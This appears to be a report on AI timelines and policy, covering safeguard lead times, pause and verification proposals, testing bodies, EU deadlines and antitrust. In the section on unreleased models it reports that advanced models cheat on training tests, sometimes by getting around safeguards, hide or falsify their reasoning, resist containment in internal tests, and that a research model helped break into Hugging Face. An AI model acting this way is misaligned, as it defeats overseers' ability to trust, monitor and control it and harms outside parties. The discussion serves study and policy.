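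Expected dates still matter because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company needs 18 months to secure its systems and starts when its best model has a time horizon of 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be 32 times as long by the time the work is finished, or about five months of human work. If it doubles every seven months, it will be only about one month. A company that waits until a model crosses the threshold will therefore be late in both cases, but its best model will be much further past the threshold if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

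An early warning level has the same problem. A warning set at a quarter of the dangerous horizon leaves two doublings, which take seven months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. To get 18 months' notice, the company would have to set the warning at a thirty-second of the dangerous horizon at the faster rate, or about a sixth at the slower one. The company therefore needs a forecast of how fast AI will improve to choose the warning level, even if its policy never mentions a year.

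Testing also uses up some of the warning time. METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic's acceleration, and at the latest rate the time horizon grows by more than 60% in that time. A threshold works as intended only if someone can tell promptly that a model has crossed it. Anthropic was slow to notice its own acceleration, which suggests that this will be hard for AI research thresholds in particular.

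Anthropic does set dates in a separate document, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 it gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The system had to be at least as good as all the participants in the company's bug bounty programme combined at getting past the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run from April to September.

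Anthropic judged its own success here, as OpenAI did with the research intern, but Anthropic's goal was more specific and had human results for comparison. A deadline suits this kind of problem, where the company has a method in mind and a way to measure whether it works. A credible date for aligning superintelligence seems harder to set because Anthropic, by Hubinger's account, has no plan for doing that yet.

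### Models that may never be released

By November 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought safeguards could catch up with their companies' strongest models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at the two companies. They told her that both companies have models far more powerful than any they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. They also said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests.

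Her sources describe two causes. More capable models find more ways to cheat on the tests used in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around their safeguards. The most advanced models also sometimes hide or falsify their written reasoning, the problem Pachocki had described. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

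Anonymous accounts like these cannot show how many employees feel this way, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do. However, Pachocki and Hubinger had said much the same under their own names two months earlier, so the concern is probably not limited to a few unhappy staff.

One option under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell weaker ones, or products built with their help. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models but do much less about misalignment. Unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, for example. A company that kept its best model to itself would probably also use it for AI research, the use most likely to lead to a rapid takeoff. An Anthropic spokesperson accepted part of this objection, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

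Multiple employees at the leading companies also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and those who knew the most about the new models feared that profit would come first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company has since delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks, to January. Six weeks is enough to fix a known security problem. If a company still needed an 18-month research project to make its next model safe, it would have to wait about 13 times as long while its competitors kept training theirs.

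## How expected dates shape public policy and proposals to slow down

A government could make every company wait at the same time, so that none fell behind by being careful. But laws take years, so the government would have to start before anyone knew whose forecast was right. In their report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues doubt that experts will agree in time. They advise governments to spend less effort predicting when AGI will arrive and more preparing for a range of possible dates.

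Sarma and colleagues take military planning as their model. Defence planners disagree about how likely an attack on Taiwan is, but they prepare for one because it is plausible and would be disastrous. A government could likewise plan for AGI in 2028 without believing it will arrive then. The researchers also want forecasts that help people choose between policies. A minister can't choose a policy knowing only that there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2029, but might be able to with an estimate that some measure would cut that chance to 15%.

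### The costs of preparing too early and too late

The usual argument for preparing early is that little is lost if transformative AI arrives later than expected. If it arrives in 2050, the government will have paid too soon for experts and testing facilities that are useful anyway. But if it arrives in the early 2030s and the government cannot test it, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. A measure that costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent is worth taking if there is more than a 1% chance of needing it. Even people who share the LEAP experts' late dates should support such a measure.

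Sarma and colleagues object that this argument can justify almost any spending if the imagined harm is large enough, and that it tends to leave out losses that are hard to count, such as research that nobody starts because of a badly designed rule. Strict rules also favour large companies that can afford to comply. If a rule does a tenth as much harm as it would prevent, it is worth having only if the chance of needing it is above 10%. On the invented forecast used earlier, with a median of 2031, that chance is 10% by the end of 2027 and 25% by the end of 2028. The date therefore matters a lot to the case for such a rule, but hardly at all to the case for hiring experts.

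| Measure | How much it depends on the date | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Expert staff, model testing, tracking of AI progress | Hardly at all | Now |
| Strict safety rules for the next models | Heavily, because they are costly if danger is far off | When models show dangerous abilities |
| Changes to education and job training | Moderately, because waiting works only if change is gradual | When effects on jobs appear |
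| Unemployment insurance and benefits that move with the worker | Moderately, but they take years to set up | Before jobs disappear |
| Ways to verify an international slowdown | Heavily, but they take years to build and negotiate | Before anyone knows whether they are needed |

The measures in the last two rows are the hardest politically, because the government has to spend money while the evidence is still unclear. If AI displaced many office workers within a year, and new unemployment insurance took three years to pass and set up, the help would arrive two years after the jobs were gone.

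### Triggers for changing course

Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make governments reconsider any plan based on a late date. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The software trigger could come soon. A two-week project is about 80 hours of work, or 1.6 doublings from METR's horizon of 27 hours. Models would have a 50% chance of completing such projects around May 2027 at the recent rate of growth, or around October 2027 at the older, slower rate. In June, Anthropic also thought AI might manage tasks of several weeks in 2027. Sarma and colleagues do not specify a success rate, but a government that insisted on 80% would have to wait until early 2028 even at the faster rate, if the invented curve from METR's method is about right.

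The research trigger may already have been met. Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by May, but code is only part of research. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift, which by Amdahl's law would require AI to do at least 75% of the work. The gain of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey would require only 29% to 50%. A trigger like this is of little use unless the government decides beforehand how to measure it and who will judge the result.

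Partly for such reasons, Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires that set off a response automatically. They point out that AI has passed professional exams and a series of difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. Since they wrote in early 2026, though, the American government has reacted to particular models twice. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Officials improvised both responses with few published rules. This suggests that governments will act once a model's capabilities alarm them, so they would do better to agree on a response in advance, even if it isn't fully automatic.

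### The European Union's new deadlines

The European Union's AI Act sets fixed dates for when its duties begin. Those for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices in August 2027. In July 2026, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The table compares the new dates with the forecasts.

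| Forecast | On 2 December 2027 | On 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | 7 working weeks | 8 working months |
| Time horizon, doubling every 7 months | 2 working weeks | 5 working weeks |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Expected during 2027 | Expected the year before |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Within his range | Just after his range |
| AGI (Hassabis) | About a year before his range | A few months before his range |
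| AGI (LEAP experts) | More than 20 years early | More than 20 years early |
| Milestone in the invented forecast | 9% chance it has arrived | 19% chance it has arrived |

A delay of 12 to 16 months hardly matters if the LEAP experts' dates are right, but if Lifland's are, an AI company will probably have automated its research before the first of these duties applies. In the invented forecast, the chance that the milestone comes before the rules for products apply rose from 6% to 19% when those rules were postponed by a year.

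But these duties cover particular uses of AI, so they would not have stopped a company from automating its research. The Act has separate rules for the developers of the most capable general models. An early date is a better argument against the delay if ordinary products change quickly. At the faster rate, a hiring tool sold in December 2027 could run on a model with a time horizon eleven times as long as today's. To follow RAND's advice, lawmakers could have kept the later dates but made the duties apply earlier if models reached a stated level of ability.

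### A body to test models before release

Several lab leaders have asked for rules that depend on what a model can do. In July, Hassabis argued in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was probably only a few years away, and proposed an American standards body to test the most capable models. He based it on FINRA, the body funded by the financial industry that supervises stockbrokers under federal oversight. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The new body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology and for a tendency to deceive. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before companies could deploy them in the United States, according to SiliconANGLE.

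Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted his proposed watchdog running before the end of 2026. Three days after he published the proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was already reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Amodei and Altman also want outside testing, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares their proposals. Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block releases from the first day, as the aviation regulator can ground aircraft. Altman wants an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies and deny those that don't comply access to advanced models and markets.

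Critics fear that such rules would entrench the largest companies, which have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complicated certification. Hassabis would put representatives of open-source developers on the body's board, which might help, but the industry would still fund its own examiner.

Early dates also create a problem for testing before release. METR took eleven weeks to assess Anthropic's acceleration, so 30 days may be too short to find subtle faults in a model. Such a test also comes too late if the danger is inside the company. A body that tested only products could have approved everything OpenAI sold without seeing the research model that helped break into Hugging Face.

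### Building the option to slow down

Anthropic's June essay on AI that builds itself ends with a proposal that covers development inside companies. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development, to give alignment research and society time to catch up. It expects that it would slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several companies in several countries would have to take part and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would achieve much less, since it would mainly change which company was ahead.

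The difficult part of a slowdown is verifying that companies comply, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A company that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic notes that earlier arms control systems took decades to build.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic is sincere about slowing down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). He also sees "zero chance" of a slowdown, if only because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the essay appeared days after the company filed to sell shares. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its promise never to train a model without knowing in advance that its safeguards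 were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone.

Kaplan's reason is at least consistent with the June proposal, which also depends on others stopping. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks without any agreement, which is some evidence of sincerity, though the sacrifice is small.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) disputes that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. Someone could agree and still want the option to pause, because models that are far from all-powerful have already broken into another company's systems.

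In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by AI company employees, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It had 1,324 signatures soon after publication, according to Willison. Amodei and Pachocki signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In an early count cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

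The modest request probably made the statement easier to sign, but Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, considers it far too mild. He objects that "emerging risks" could mean today's security problems or the end of humanity, and that better security and oversight would not restrain a superintelligence. Mowshowitz agrees that the statement understates the danger but thinks the vagueness was worth it because it let people with quite different timelines sign.

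### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July. It describes a future the group would like to see, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the agreement would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones. The group thinks they could find about 98.5% of the existing chips, which they would move to data centres that both sides' auditors could inspect.

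From the early 2030s, both countries would let AI become more capable at the same agreed pace, then stop in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts. Companies could use these systems widely, but only from guarded data centres. Large numbers of copies of the systems would work on alignment, and people would allow superintelligence only after that work had succeeded.

The group does not want to go much slower, because agreements break down. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that had hidden the remaining 1.5% of chips could also develop dangerous AI on its own after somewhat more than a decade. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until a small laboratory could do the same.

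China may be the biggest obstacle to a slowdown agreement. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) thinks China is determined to erase the American lead in computing power and is interested in safeguards mainly as a way to reduce that lead. The AI Futures Project thinks China might accept an agreement for a similar reason, because a country that is behind gains from enforced parity. The same reasoning makes American agreement less plausible.

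Supporters of faster AI development object to the delay itself. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and in the story the economy grows faster than ever during the slowdown. Still, people who don't expect superintelligence until the 2050s have no reason to accept such an intrusive agreement to delay it until 2040.

Very early dates are also a problem for Plan A. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for monitoring the data centres would take one to two years to prepare. If work started in July 2026, it would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but the Lifland group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. On that forecast, the two governments might have to agree to slow down before they could fully check each other. The monitoring technology is therefore the most urgent part of the plan, and researchers can develop it before there is any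 agreement.

### Whether early forecasts make things worse

Publishing an early forecast may help make it come true. Sarma and colleagues observe that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up development. Moore's law, for example, began as an observation about chips and became a target for manufacturers, who knew they would fall behind competitors if they missed it.

An early date can also make cooperation harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. All of them would be better off if everyone slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Companies that expect to compete for decades have some reason to keep an agreement, because the others can retaliate if they break it. Companies that expect to automate AI research in 2028 have less reason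 to, because one that cheats may win before the others can respond.

The best reply is that the companies don't need public forecasts to race. They can see their own models improving, and they have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars to chips. If outside forecasters stopped publishing, governments would lose information that the companies would mostly still have. Early dates can also encourage restraint, as they did for many who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, though so far they have led to more calls for a slowdown than actual slowing.

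People may also stop listening if 2028 passes without AGI. The invented forecast puts the chance of that at 75%, so a forecaster could give exactly the right probabilities and still look foolish to people who remember only the most likely year, as some newspapers did with *AI 2027*. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking companies to pause large training runs for six months. No company did (Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*), and AI caused no catastrophe in those six months, which makes the next request easier to dismiss.

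Forecasters can reduce this risk by giving probabilities and by asking for measures that depend on what AI can do. If a law applies only once models can complete month-long projects, its supporters don't lose credibility if that takes until 2035. Predicting too late a date can also damage credibility, as the researchers' forecast about the Millennium Prize problems did. A government that relied on that forecast would have had less warning than one that relied on the lab leaders.

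### The antitrust dispute

American companies that agreed to slow down together could be breaking the law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering whether they had a good purpose. Felstead explains that a joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for leaving, would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

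Safety may not be an accepted defence under antitrust law if AI companies agree to slow down. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the US Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company that lost could have to pay three times the damages, so its lawyers might advise against an agreement even if the company had a fair chance of winning.

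On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The case looks difficult to win on Felstead's account of the law, because a company that decides for itself to slow down has not made an agreement. Anthropic's statement that it would slow down if others did is closer to an offer, which is still not an agreement. The suit can still discourage cooperation if lawyers tell executives to stop discussing the subject in public.

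The leaders disagree about how much the law prevents. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on the issue in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Guidance would reassure companies about the federal agencies, but it would not bind the courts or prevent private suits like the subscribers'. Felstead considers a law from Congress the cleanest solution. If it required developers to stop at a stated level of ability, they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Writing in June, he saw no sign that such a law was coming soon.
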